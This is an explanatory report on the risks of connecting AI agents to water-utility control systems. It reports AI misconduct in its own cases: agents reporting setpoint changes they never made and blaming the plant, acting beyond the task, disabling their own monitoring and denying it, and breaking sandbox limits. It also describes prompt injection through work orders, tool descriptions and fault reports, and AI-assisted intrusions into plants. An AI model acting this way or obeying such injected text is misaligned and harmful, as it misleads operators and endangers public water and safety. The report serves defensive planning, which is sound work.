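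The simulated chemical plant has faults that were missing in Korea, including leaks, broken pumps and biased sensors, with up to three at once. It also has 22 alarms and 11 automatic safety functions that the agents could not bypass. Most of the agents did well at replacing a failed pump with a standby, the task most familiar to a water utility. They usually failed when a vessel leaked or the condenser lost its cooling. In the four scenarios with lost cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz found no single permitted action that would have kept the plant within its limits, so the best decision was to call for help.

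These results probably overstate the agents' performance, because the simulation paused the plant while the agent worked. In the fastest scenario, the plant shuts down 6.9 minutes after a pump fails. The slowest set-up, Mistral 7B with a simulation to check its plans, took an average of 6.75 minutes to make a decision. Detecting the fault would have taken longer than the time left. In the heater study, the physical plant kept running while the model worked. Replies took 34 seconds on average and up to 73, and by then the temperatures had often changed, which confused the model and led to further rounds of correction.

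The models in the chemical plant study were small and well behind the best of late 2026, but a larger model may not fix every error. In a follow-up on six difficult scenarios, both GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini sometimes proposed sending more liquid back to the column from a drum that was already draining, even when given the relevant information.

The grid results differ because the agents had different tasks. In *GridMind* the agent recognised what the user wanted and passed a well-defined calculation to conventional software. GridDebugAgent had to decide what to change. Its repair rate fell from 61.5% on a network of 14 connection points to 23.1% on one of 57, partly because the larger networks needed more steps than it had available. Even incomplete repairs often helped, and violations across all cases fell from 497 to 237. A regional grid has thousands of connection points and,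 unlike these simulations, keeps changing between the agent's steps.

Results from manufacturing are similar. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), agents planned production sequences for 50 requests, and 88% of the sequences ran and met their goal. None of these tests involved a water network, and the tasks are too different to average their success rates into an estimate for one. The kinds of error are more useful than the rates, because the same errors could occur at the town tank.

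### Wrong tags and wrong units

Joo and Kim built nine tasks from their plant's records to test what information an agent needs. Each task had a plausible wrong answer, such as misplacing a humidity sensor whose label suggests the wrong location. Four open-weight models nearly always gave that answer when they were given only PLC addresses and raw numbers. Adding the names and units from the plant's display raised the share of trials that avoided the mistake by 54.6 percentage points, to 60.5%. Adding a written description of the sensors, their known faults and the links between machines raised it to 80.2%, though mainly in tasks where the description contained the answer.

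A tag's name leaves out much of what operators know about it. At the Korean plant, staff ignore the dew-point sensor inside the chamber because it reads high, but an agent would be unlikely to learn that from the sensor's label. Agents also have trouble with links between machines. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) discusses a set of 467 industrial maintenance scenarios in which agents' failures clustered around counting across records, combining data sources and working out how pieces of equipment relate.

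An agent can write a setting in the wrong unit without any check catching the error. Suppose a pump's start level is stored as a percentage of the tank's 6 m depth, and an agent that wants the pump to start at 3 m writes "3" instead of "50". The PLC accepts the value because 3% is a legal setting, and the pump will now start at 18 cm. If the agent reads the tag back to confirm the change, it gets "3", as expected. The first visible sign is that the water keeps falling past the level where the pump normally starts.

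An agent may also have a correct reading and not use it. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) describes tests in which users contradicted sensor readings that were always correct. The models tended to follow the user, and readings given as numbers had almost no influence on their answers. The tests were about sensors in everyday surroundings, not industrial plant, but an operator who remarks that a tank must be nearly full could similarly influence an agent more than the level reading does.

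### Invented readings, causes and actions

Joo and Kim measured how often agents running a plant made unsupported statements by comparing each factual claim with the evidence available to the agent at that moment. In runs with GLM-5.2, between 24% and 68% of the claims were unsupported. Many of these came from turns in which the model answered without calling a tool, so it had no fresh data. With gpt-5.6-sol, which read the plant's data in every turn, between 4% and 19% of the claims were unsupported.

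In at least four of the 14 runs, an agent reported setpoint changes that it had not made. In the worst case, which lasted three hours and ten minutes, the agent issued no commands but reported five changes, and for four of them it gave values it had supposedly read back from the plant. It noticed twice that the setpoint hadn't moved, and blamed the plant.

At the town tank, an agent might report at 22:00 that it has started the pump and that the level is rising from 2.5 m. If the pump is off, the tank reaches the fire reserve half an hour later. The false report can do harm without the agent acting on the equipment, because the operator has no reason to start a pump that is supposedly running. An operator who has come to trust the agent is also less likely to check. An invented cause can mislead operators in the same way, for example into sending a crew to repair a healthy valve. A mismatch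 between the agent's account and a record that the agent doesn't write, such as the control server's command log, is a sign of this failure. GridDebugAgent's test reran the network simulation after each attempt and ignored the agent's own account of whether it had succeeded.

### When the plant changes

CISA and ASD's ACSC note that a change to the process alone can make a model drift. Suppose the pump's impeller wears until the pump delivers 360 m³ an hour instead of 450. The tank now fills at (360 − 300)/300 = 0.2 m an hour instead of 0.5. An agent still using the 450 figure starts the pump at 22:00 with the tank at 2.5 m and forecasts a level of 5 m by 03:00, but the tank reaches only 3.5 m. Nothing has tripped, and the only sign is a gap between the forecast and measured levels that grows as the pump wears.

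The outdated figure here is more likely to be in the agent's instructions, a manual, or a year of historian data from before the wear began than in the language model itself. A vendor's update to the model can also change how the agent behaves, even when nothing at the plant has changed.

Even if a maintenance crew logs the worn impeller and the new figure, the agent may never read the entry. Joo and Kim's agents could search the plant's operating journal, where staff had recorded earlier incidents and what they had learned from them. The agents used the search tool in only 4 of 80 diagnosis trials, and two of the four models never used it. When the lesson from the 0% humidity incident was in their instructions, the agents named the faulty reading as the trigger and earned full marks for that point, but they earned only a third of the marks when the lesson was just in the journal.

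### Chasing the target it was given

Bochman recalls that Schneier, speaking at the SANS summit, compared AI agents to a genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher didn't want. Instructions to an agent can go wrong in the same way, because nobody writes down everything a good operator takes for granted.

A manager might tell the agent to keep the tank above 2 m at the lowest possible power cost. Power gets cheaper at 22:00, so the cheapest plan is to let the tank fall to just above 2 m by then every evening. This follows the instruction and lowers the power bill, but if the pump then fails to start, the town begins drawing on its fire reserve almost at once. A tank at 4 m would have given a crew two hours to fix the pump. An experienced operator would probably have kept some of that margin without being told. The reports to management show only the savings, although the level trend shows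 the tank's evening low point falling.

In the chemical plant, an agent using GPT-5 nano responded to a leaking drum by lowering the drum's level setpoint. This brought the target closer to the falling level, but it also made the controls draw more liquid out of the drum. The plant shut down about 13 minutes after the leak began, whereas it would have lasted about 36 minutes with no agent. When a check simulated each plan first, the agent instead reduced the plant's throughput and its demand on the drum, and the plant kept running.

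### Going beyond the task

At the Korean plant, every command passed through a separate safety program with a list of permitted setpoints and limits on each change. The agents sent 61 commands, and the program blocked 25. Fifteen of these were for a setpoint that wasn't permitted in that run, and most of the others would have changed the permitted setpoint by more than the limit. Joo and Kim had told the agents the goal but not which setpoint they could use, so the agents weren't disobeying instructions. Eleven of the 15 would have changed the chilled-water temperature, which the plant's own guidance recommends adjusting together with the supply air. An engineer might have suggested the same change. But without the safety program, a write that looked like any other would have changed a second machine that nobody had asked the agent to touch.

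Outside industry, agents have sometimes gone past limits that were much clearer. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases in which agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, and one of the agents falsely denied doing so. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported on a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, was supposed to retrieve data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The testers had left internet access on and turned off the safeguards that Anthropic's general-release models have.

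Newer models are less likely to use credentials or files from outside the environment they were given. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5 used outside credentials or files in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Because the sandbox was weakened on purpose, these rates don't predict how often an agent would misuse a SCADA login. They do suggest that a utility shouldn't count on an agent to ignore an engineer's password left on a server where the agent can find it.

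### Agents and controllers in conflict

Two agents can each follow reasonable instructions and together run a plant badly. Suppose one agent saves money by stopping a pump whenever power is expensive, and another protects the supply by starting it whenever the tank is below 4 m. Both agents check conditions every ten minutes, with their checks five minutes apart. On an expensive afternoon with the tank just below 4 m, the pump runs for five minutes, then stops for five. That makes six starts an hour, more than many large motors can tolerate for long. The pump delivers an average of 225 m³ an hour against a demand of 300 m³, so the tank level falls by 0.25 m an hour while the pump still uses expensive power. Each agent's log, read alone, shows sensible commands, and the conflict is visible only in the pump's own record of starts and stops.

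A single agent can come into similar conflict with the plant's existing automation. The simulated chemical plant has eight conventional control loops, each adjusting its own valve or heater. In one scenario, the reactor's gas vent gradually lost capacity. Agents acting unchecked repeatedly cut throughput and changed the pressure setpoint, which upset the balance between the reactor and the distillation column. The plant kept running past the point where the fault would have stopped it without an agent, and the fault then cleared. But the agents' changes had left a drum in the distillation section running low, which shut the plant down nearly an hour later. Someone investigating that shutdown would start with the drum, although the drum itself had no fault.

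An agent can also mistake normal automation for a fault. One of Joo and Kim's tasks concerned two unscheduled stops of a drying unit. The unit's own control logic had stopped it, but it was tempting to conclude that something had broken. An agent that responds to such a stop by restarting the unit could end up restarting it repeatedly.

### Mistakes that people and PLCs also make

Most of these failures also occur without AI. A stuck sensor gives the same wrong reading to a PLC, an operator and an agent. People confuse units, control loops work against each other, and a manager's cost target can erode safety margins. In their heater study, Vyas and Mercangöz write that operators under stress often work from memory instead of following the procedure, and that they have little experience with rare faults and little time to respond to them, often during a flood of alarms.

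An agent mainly changes how often these errors happen and how fast they spread. It could reduce them, since it can compare a level with pump flow every minute all night without tiring. But if it misreads a unit, the mistake, like a copied logic error, can reach every station that shares the agent before anyone has looked at the first one, whereas several operators are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same evening.

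Two of the failures are new compared with a PLC, whose fixed logic can't use a setpoint that nobody programmed into it and doesn't report changes it never made. People can do both, but an operator who logged five invented setpoint changes, complete with readings, would be falsifying records, and colleagues would treat it as serious misconduct. The Korean agents mixed such reports with accurate ones and had no apparent reason to deceive anyone, so the usual ways of judging a colleague's reliability don't help much. An agent may also need someone to put the lesson of an incident into its instructions, whereas an operator who was on shift when a frozen sensor emptied the tank will probably remember it for years.

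None of this shows whether an agent would do better or worse than the people it assists. Stops in the chemical plant fell from 18 to as few as five with an agent, but the 18 came from a plant with neither an agent nor an operator responding to faults. A trained operator might have started the standby pumps just as quickly. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest testing human operators on the same scenarios, which would be a fairer comparison.

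## How an attacker can exploit an agent's access

Someone who wants to empty the town tank can deliberately cause the same errors that a stuck sensor or a misread unit causes by accident. Because the agent already has the permissions the attack requires, the attacker does not have to reach the PLC directly. It may be enough to influence what the agent reads, tamper with a program it depends on, or steal its login.

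### Instructions hidden in plant text

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text in data that an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. A language model receives the operator's request, its tool descriptions, an alarm message and a page from a pump manual as one stream of text, and has to work out from the content which parts to obey. Developers train models to put the user's request first, but this is a learned tendency, and no mechanism guarantees that the model will follow it the way a PLC executes its program.

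Malicious instructions are harder to recognise in industrial text because work orders and manuals consist largely of instructions. A command to stop a pump would look out of place on an ordinary web page, but in a work order, "Keep the pump off until the crew has finished" may be a genuine order that protects someone working on the motor. Ignoring it would be dangerous, and a filter that removed every command from a work order would remove the genuine ones too. To tell a genuine order from a false one, the agent needs to know who wrote it and with what authority, but a free-text field seldom records that in a form the agent can check.

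| Text the agent reads | What the attacker must already control | What the text can do with no agent | What an agent with write access adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag descriptions, alarm text | A SCADA engineering login, or a project file that an engineer will import | Confuse operators | Little if the attacker has the login, which can already command the plant; a way to send commands if the attacker has only the file |
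| Work orders, shift notes | A staff or contractor account in an office system | Send a crew on a false errand | Plant commands from an office account |
| Manuals, vendor bulletins | The place the utility gets the document from | Mislead an engineer who believes it | Plant commands from someone with no account at the utility |
| Customers' fault reports | A web form or an email address | Waste staff time | Plant commands from any member of the public |

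An AI agent helps attackers most when they have little access of their own. An attacker with an engineering login does not need to manipulate the agent, but one who can only submit a fault report would have no way to control a pump without it.

An agent that can both read fault reports and write to the plant gives control of the pump to anyone who can get a convincing paragraph in front of it. Either ability is much less dangerous without the other. If the agent reads fault reports but cannot write to the plant, a person still decides what happens to the pump. If it can write but reads only numbers from the PLC, an attacker cannot send it written instructions and has to falsify the measurements.

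Because many agents keep notes between tasks, an agent can read false text in one task and act on it in another. An agent that summarises fault reports in the morning could save a false line about the tank as a fact, then rely on it when it schedules the pump that night. By then, the original text may not appear in the agent's current instructions.

### How often injections succeed

The clearest published attack success rates are from 2025. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025) describes 123 test cases against an agent that operates a web browser. Attacks succeeded in 23.6% of cases without added protections and in 11.2% with them. In November 2025, the company reported a rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 with newer safeguards, but it used different tests.

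A low attack success rate measured on a fixed set of attacks may not last once attackers adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, using attacks tuned to each defence. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but the tuned attacks got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Repeated attempts also help attackers. In a public contest described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025), participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents. Only about 3% succeeded, yet most agents broke most of the rules under test within 10 to 100 attempts.

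None of these rates comes from an agent with SCADA or historian tools, and the models are a year or more old. A utility's rate could be lower, because newer models may resist better and few outsiders can put text into a SCADA project. It could also be higher, because plant documents are full of real orders, so a false one may not stand out. The number of attempts an attacker gets probably matters most. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of working, a single false work order would nearly always fail, but 50 would have a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64% chance of at least one success. An attacker could easily submit 50 entries through a public web form, but an engineer would probably notice 50 strange tag descriptions.

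### False readings that agree with each other

An attacker can also falsify the measurements an agent uses without changing its instructions. To do this, the attacker must control a sensor, the link between the PLC and the control centre, or a database the agent reads. Comparing a water tank's level with its pump's status and the town's demand exposes a frozen level sensor, but an attacker who controls two of these values can make them agree.

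Suppose the tank is at 4.5 m at 20:00 and the agent is holding the pump off until the level reaches 3 m. The town draws 300 m³ an hour, which lowers the true level by 1 m an hour. The attacker halves both rates in the data, so the demand tag shows 150 m³ an hour and the level tag falls by 0.5 m an hour. The two tags are consistent, and the trend looks like an evening of low demand. The level tag reaches 3 m at 23:00 and the agent starts the pump, as instructed. By then the true level is 1.5 m and a quarter of the fire reserve is gone.

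As with a frozen reading, the risk the agent adds depends on where the attacker falsifies the data. If the attacker can alter only the historian's copy in the office network, the damage without an agent would mostly be to reports and forecasts. Using an agent that relies on that copy to decide when the pump runs makes an office database part of the control loop. The control room's low-level alarm does not use that copy, so it would still sound half an hour before the agent acted. An operator who trusts the alarm over the agent could save most of the reserve.

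### Tools, keys and other agents

A tool server sits between the agent and the plant, so whoever controls it can change both the agent's commands and the results it gets back. The agent might ask for a start level of 3.0 m, while the server writes 0.3 m and then reports 3.0 m when the agent checks. Reading a value back guards against most errors, but it fails here because the answer comes through the same compromised server. To control the server, an attacker must first control its developer's account, the site that distributes the software, or the computer it runs on. The agent's permissions then give the attacker a working login to the SCADA gateway, and a false command can go unnoticed in the agent's steady flow of commands.

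An add-on with no plant permissions can also be dangerous. The model takes every tool's description as input when selecting which one to call, so an attacker can put a prompt injection in a description. For example, the description of a weather tool that the utility connected to improve demand forecasts could contain text that affects how the agent uses its pump tool. Reviewing each tool's permissions separately would not find this, because the weather tool needs no plant permissions.

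Stealing the agent's credentials is simpler. The attacker needs access to wherever they are stored, such as a settings file on an engineer's laptop. The attacker can then bypass the agent, along with its instructions, its tendency to refuse risky actions and any limits in its tool server. Stolen agent credentials are also easy to use. Agents have to work without a person present, so their logins usually can't require a code sent to someone's phone, and a login at 03:00 is normal for an agent that runs all night.

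An attacker can reach more systems when agents trust each other's requests. Suppose a utility has one agent that reads email and another that schedules pumps, and lets the first pass requests to the second. An attacker who can send an email then has an indirect route to the pumps, even though the scheduling agent never reads anything from outside, because it trusts requests from the email agent. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because someone without its authority tricks it into using that authority on their behalf. The risk comes from combining the email agent's exposure to outside messages with the scheduling agent's permissions, so neither agent looks alarming when reviewed alone.

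### Attackers with their own agents: the office network

In all of these cases the attacker uses the utility's own agent, or its access, to attack the plant. Outsiders can also use their own AI, which is a separate risk that a utility faces whether or not it connects an agent. Most of the recent evidence concerns this second risk, but it is still relevant to deciding whether to connect one, because an intruder's AI has to find, get into and understand systems that an authorised agent can already use.

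Many intrusions begin in the office network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models attack simulated company networks, the hardest of which so far is Zero Energy. Despite its name, it imitates the IT network of a company doing sensitive commercial research and includes no industrial plant. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that AISI planted no route for the models to find. The two OpenAI models found their own in every completed run.

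Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of about $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and the network was smaller than most companies' networks. A configuration mistake also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended, though it didn't give them a login. That is only mildly reassuring for a utility, because an attacker who tricks one employee into opening a malicious file may start with similar access. Real networks have users and cloud services, which give an intruder more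 to search but also more ways in.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that pace. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial control network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

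Attacks on better-protected targets still fail some of the time. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware in which GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% and 17%, respectively. Neither model solved any in the top category.

Safeguards on commercial models protect a utility less if attackers can get a similar model without them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's filters. AISI found that open-weight models trailed the leading models on cyber tasks by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025. It cautioned that this finding could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

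If an intruder's AI can search an office network for a few hundred dollars, it will probably find the computer that runs the utility's agent. That computer may contain a list of the plant's tags and a way into the plant. Without the agent, the intruder would still need to find a way in from the office network.

### The boundary: a water utility in Monterrey

In one real intrusion, an attacker's AI reached this boundary but failed to cross it. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used commercial AI models to help compromise several Mexican government organisations. Gambit Security recovered the attacker's materials and asked Dragos to study the part involving a municipal water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Dragos examined more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI, and published its findings in *AI in the Breach*.

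The attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and had Anthropic's Claude explore it. OpenAI's GPT models sorted the collected data and wrote it up in Spanish. The attacker had shown no previous interest in OT, but within hours Claude had identified a server running an industrial gateway, a program that passes data between the plant and office systems, and had marked it as a valuable target. The gateway's web page asked for a single password. Claude studied the vendor's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None of them worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had breached the OT environment.

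Claude also wrote the attacker's main program, 17,000 lines of Python with 49 modules, and kept revising it as parts failed. The techniques were all publicly known. Dragos assessed that AI made the attacker faster and helped them notice a plant they might otherwise have overlooked, but gave them no new ability to attack industrial equipment. The company also wrote that it had not seen AI autonomously disrupt infrastructure in real attacks.

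That assessment deserves weight because it is based on an actual intrusion, but the models involved date from last winter. Dragos also concludes that prevention isn't enough and that utilities need to monitor their OT networks, though Dragos sells such monitoring. The case only partly supports this advice, because a preventive measure, a password that Claude could not guess, appears to have stopped the attacker.

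An authorised agent could have weakened that one barrier. An agent on the utility's office network with access to the gateway would have needed the password, and a copy would probably have been on a computer that the attacker could search. The attacker's main program already had modules for collecting stored credentials. There is no sign that this utility had such an agent, but another utility could create the same weakness by connecting one.

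### Across the boundary: Booz Allen's lab

How much further an AI could get seems to depend heavily on the model. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes research in which the security company Frenos gave ten unnamed models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan attacks. Across 2,520 attempts at a complete plan, the best three models succeeded about 90% of the time. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded between 17.9% and 31.9% of the time, and the best American open-weight model 5.2%. A plan that was counted as successful in this research may still fail on real equipment, because a device can reject a command or a person can notice the attack.

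*Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which the consultancy Booz Allen had AI models attack an isolated copy of a manufacturing plant in Virginia. The copy had hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a SCADA system, a motor drive and a robotic arm, arranged in the layered zones of a working factory. Booz Allen gave the models the network's boundaries but no engineering documents. The models achieved all eight attack goals, and in the last one took control of the arm and moved it. In one run, a model got from the outer edge of the network into the control zone in just over 16 minutes.

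The eight-out-of-eight result counts goals reached, not attempts, so it isn't a success rate. The models also had to wait for a person's approval before taking any physical action. Firewalls and other defences slowed them or raised warnings, one controller at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting prevented a remote motor start. The models often found another way. They mostly relied on the devices' own protocols and default passwords, as a skilled engineer might have done, so the test partly measured how well the plant had been set up. A utility that has changed its default passwords would be harder to attack, though the test does not show by how much.

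In the SCADA system, a model found that one gateway had live, authenticated connections to 14 devices, including every PLC the model had identified. Whoever controlled the gateway could send commands to all 14 without logging in to any of them, and could also, in the model's words, "make the operator screens lie." A gateway needs those connections to do its job, whether or not the utility uses AI. But if a utility gives an agent write access to such a gateway, an attacker who takes over the agent can use the connections as far as the agent's account allows.

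Outside the laboratory, people have also gained access to utilities' equipment. Pogorelec writes that in the six months before October 2026, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and took a gas-turbine plant in the UK offline for four days. Even a failed attempt can do damage because, as Sabin notes, industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic or commands.

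### The last step: from a PLC to the process

An attacker who can send data to a PLC still has to work out how to harm the process. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured this step separately in *PLCBench*. They connected four commercial PLCs, from Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, to simulations of four processes, including a single water tank with a simple on-off control. Five models each tried three times to drive the process into a harmful state for every combination of PLC and process, for a total of 240 runs.

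Each agent received the PLC's network address, a description of the process and a goal, such as raising the tank above 85% of its capacity. It was not told which protocol the PLC used or where the PLC stored any value. It had an hour and up to 100 actions, and it succeeded if it held the harmful state for 30 seconds. Zhou and colleagues scored the runs from network and process records and ignored the agents' own reports.

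The agents succeeded in 75 runs, or 31.3%. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, while the others succeeded in between 5 (DeepSeek V4 Pro) and 15 (Gemini 3.5 Flash). The table shows how many runs reached each stage and what a utility's authorised agent might already have at that point.

| Stage | Runs that reached it, of 240 | What an authorised agent might already have |
|---|---|---|
| Found the PLC's service | 191 | A configured connection |
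| Read valid data | 142 | A working tool for reading |
| Wrote a value that the PLC accepted | 141 | A tool for writing, if the utility allows it |
| Wrote a value that affects the process | 137 | Tag names, units and descriptions |
| Kept the process in a warning state for 5 seconds | 115 | Live readings and years of trends |
| Kept it in the harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 | The same readings and trends |

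Of the 165 failed runs, 98 ended before the agent had read a single valid value, mostly on two of the PLCs. All 60 runs on the Beckhoff controller found its service, but only 12 read any data. On the Mitsubishi controller, only 12 runs found the service at all. An unfamiliar protocol was therefore a considerable obstacle, at least for these models. A tool server removes that obstacle, because an attacker who takes over an authorised agent can ask for a tag by name without knowing which protocol the PLC uses.

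The physical process was the other obstacle. In 62 runs, the agent changed a value that mattered but could not produce the harmful state for long enough. Some goals were difficult by design. In one process, the agent had to keep the temperature above 130°C while an automatic trip at 135°C forced cooling. On the Siemens and Schneider PLCs, the four models other than GPT 5.5 succeeded in 15 of 24 runs with the single tank, but in only 3 of 24 with a system of four connected tanks. A town tank with one pump is closer to the single-tank case, although an attacker might want to empty it rather than overfill it.

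When Zhou and colleagues gave the agents a fuller view of the process and its control loops, the share that succeeded, among those that made a relevant write, rose from 44.2% to 64.0%. SCADA and historian data could provide a similar view, so read-only access would be useful to an attacker who had found another way to send commands.

The 31.3% is not an estimate of the danger to a working plant. The agents started with a network path to the PLC, which a well-designed network would block, and no operator was there to respond. On the other hand, the test counted a model's explicit refusal as a failure, barred the agents from reprogramming the controllers, and gave them only an hour. A real attacker would not be held to these limits.

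## Deciding whether to connect an agent, and testing it first

Connecting an agent exposes a plant to the agent's mistakes and gives attackers another way in, so a utility should connect one only to solve a specific problem that justifies the risk. It helps to state that operating problem first, then check whether a simpler tool solves it, find the worst thing a wrong action could do to the plant, choose the least access that does the job, and finally write down what would make the utility withdraw the agent.

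### The operating problem

CISA and ASD's ACSC offer an example to follow in their fictional case about generator failures, which cause long outages and high maintenance costs. The system must warn of failures 30 days ahead. Its targets are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs, and a 10% gain in overall equipment effectiveness, a standard measure that combines availability, speed and quality. Collecting the data must not push the network past 80% of its bandwidth, and false alarms must be rare and give staff enough context to act on.

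After a year, anyone can check whether the system met these targets. A real utility would have to add a baseline, because downtime varies from year to year and a 25% drop may be luck. It would also have to replace "rare" with a number. Suppose a utility has ten generators, one of which fails each year, and the system checks each one daily. That makes 3,650 checks a year, so even a 1% false alarm rate would produce about 36 false warnings for every real failure.

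For the town tank, the operating problem might be that the pump uses too much expensive power. Suppose the pump draws 100 kW, and power costs 10 cents less per kilowatt-hour between 22:00 and 06:00. The pump has to run 16 hours a day to meet a steady demand of 300 m³ an hour. With the current start and stop levels of 3 m and 5 m, an average of 5.3 of those hours fall in the cheap period.

### Simpler tools

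The cheapest fix is a clock in the PLC that switches the pump between two pairs of start and stop levels. During the day, the pump starts when the tank is at 3.0 m and stops at 3.5 m, which leaves room in the tank. At night it starts at 5.0 m and stops at 5.5 m, so it fills the tank on cheap power. The town uses 2,400 m³ during the eight cheap hours, and the pump can deliver more than that only if the tank has room to store it.

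| Method | Water stored overnight | Pumping on cheap power | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present levels | None, on average | 5.3 hours a day | – |
| Clock in the PLC | 600 m³ | 6.7 hours | $4,900 |
| Perfect planning between 3.0 m and 5.5 m | 750 m³ | 7.0 hours | $6,100 |
| Perfect planning between 2 m and 6 m | 1,200 m³ | 8.0 hours | $9,700 |

Even a perfect agent would save only about $1,200 a year more than the clock, before the utility paid for the agent or for anyone to supervise it. The larger saving in the last row requires letting the tank fall to the edge of its fire reserve every evening. The tank would also have less margin with the clock, staying about 1.25 m above the reserve for most of the day, compared with an average of 2 m now. Real demand varies, which makes planning more valuable, but a conventional forecasting program can plan as well.

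*Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes a similar comparison with a real system, made by engineers at GE Vernova, which makes turbines and their controllers. Their assistant, used at two gas plants, helps engineers trace which conditions can shut a turbine down. The first version used a vision model to read the control logic from a 6,979-page PDF. This took 3.1 hours on four high-end processors, and only about half of the connections it extracted were correct. Controls engineers then told them that the software used to write the logic could export it as a structured file, which took less than ten seconds to load.

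In the second version of Fu and Gabriel's assistant, an agent chose, step by step, among eight kinds of search. Replacing the agent's planning with a fixed plan for each kind of question cut the text the model had to process to a twentieth and the typical waiting time to a third. The language model now interprets questions that simple rules can't, and explains the search results. If a name matches several parts of the logic, the assistant asks which one the user means. Fu and Gabriel generated their 40 test questions from templates, which probably favours fixed plans, but they had built the agent themselves and had little reason to understate its performance. They would keep agents for problems where nobody can list the steps in advance, which rules out refilling a tank.

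### The worst physical consequence

If a simpler tool isn't enough, the utility should find out how much harm a wrong action could cause. Cyber-informed engineering, which Idaho National Laboratory promotes for industrial plant, starts with the possible physical damage and works back to the controls. Training slides from the American Public Works Association summarize the idea in two questions: "What are my disaster scenarios?" and "How do I turn them into nuisances?" (APWA).

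A related method from the same laboratory sets out the steps in more detail. Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2020), in *CCE Phase 1*, tell the team to assume that an attacker already has every credential and understands the plant. The team then does the following:

1. It agrees on a threshold of harm, such as an outage that costs more than a million dollars to repair.
2. It lists events that would cross the threshold, drawing on past human errors, equipment failures and natural disasters as well as attacks.
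3. It removes events that nobody could cause by digital means.
4. It scores the rest for severity, on criteria such as the area affected, duration, safety and cost. Each criterion gets 0, 1, 3 or 5.

This first phase gives little weight to likelihood, which suits a decision about an agent because nobody has good figures for how often agents fail on real plant. The phase also assumes that an intruder has credentials. That is pessimistic for an ordinary intruder but accurate for an authorised agent, which has a login and permission to use it.

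*Cyber-Informed Engineering Workbook* (Wright and Lampe, 2024) includes a training exercise about a fictional small water utility that can accept downtime of less than a day but not damage to equipment it needs. The same threshold works for the town tank. The scores below are illustrative, and a real team would debate them.

| Event | Action that would cause it | Area | Duration | Safety | Cost | Total |
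|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank overflows | Holding the pump on | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Fire reserve runs short | Setting the start level too low | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Tank runs dry | Holding the pump off for five hours | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 12 |
| Pump is destroyed | Starting and stopping it rapidly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

An empty tank is serious, but burning out the town's only pump is worse because the town then can't refill the tank. *Cyber-Informed Engineering Water Booster Pump Station Case Study Slides* (Lampe and Wright, 2024) uses the same pump failure as its worst case and assumes an 18-month outage, which is a teaching figure not derived from a real incident.

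An agent can do this damage by changing setpoints, without sending a start or stop command. With the tank at 4 m, raising the start level to 4.5 m turns the pump on. Lowering the start level to 3.0 m and the stop level to 3.5 m turns it off again. An agent that kept correcting itself could cycle the pump this way even if each setpoint was within a sensible range.

Lampe and Wright solve the problem with a timer relay, a small device in the pump's control circuit that can make the pump wait before restarting. They prefer controls that depend on physics, have no network connection, and are visible to someone standing in the pump house. The relay would not keep the tank from running dry, so the utility might add a float switch that starts the pump when the water falls to 2.5 m. *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation* (Lampe and Gold, 2025) calls such devices boundary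 mechanisms because they back up a digital limit with a physical one. Engineers can also replace digital logic with a physical mechanism, or run the two side by side.

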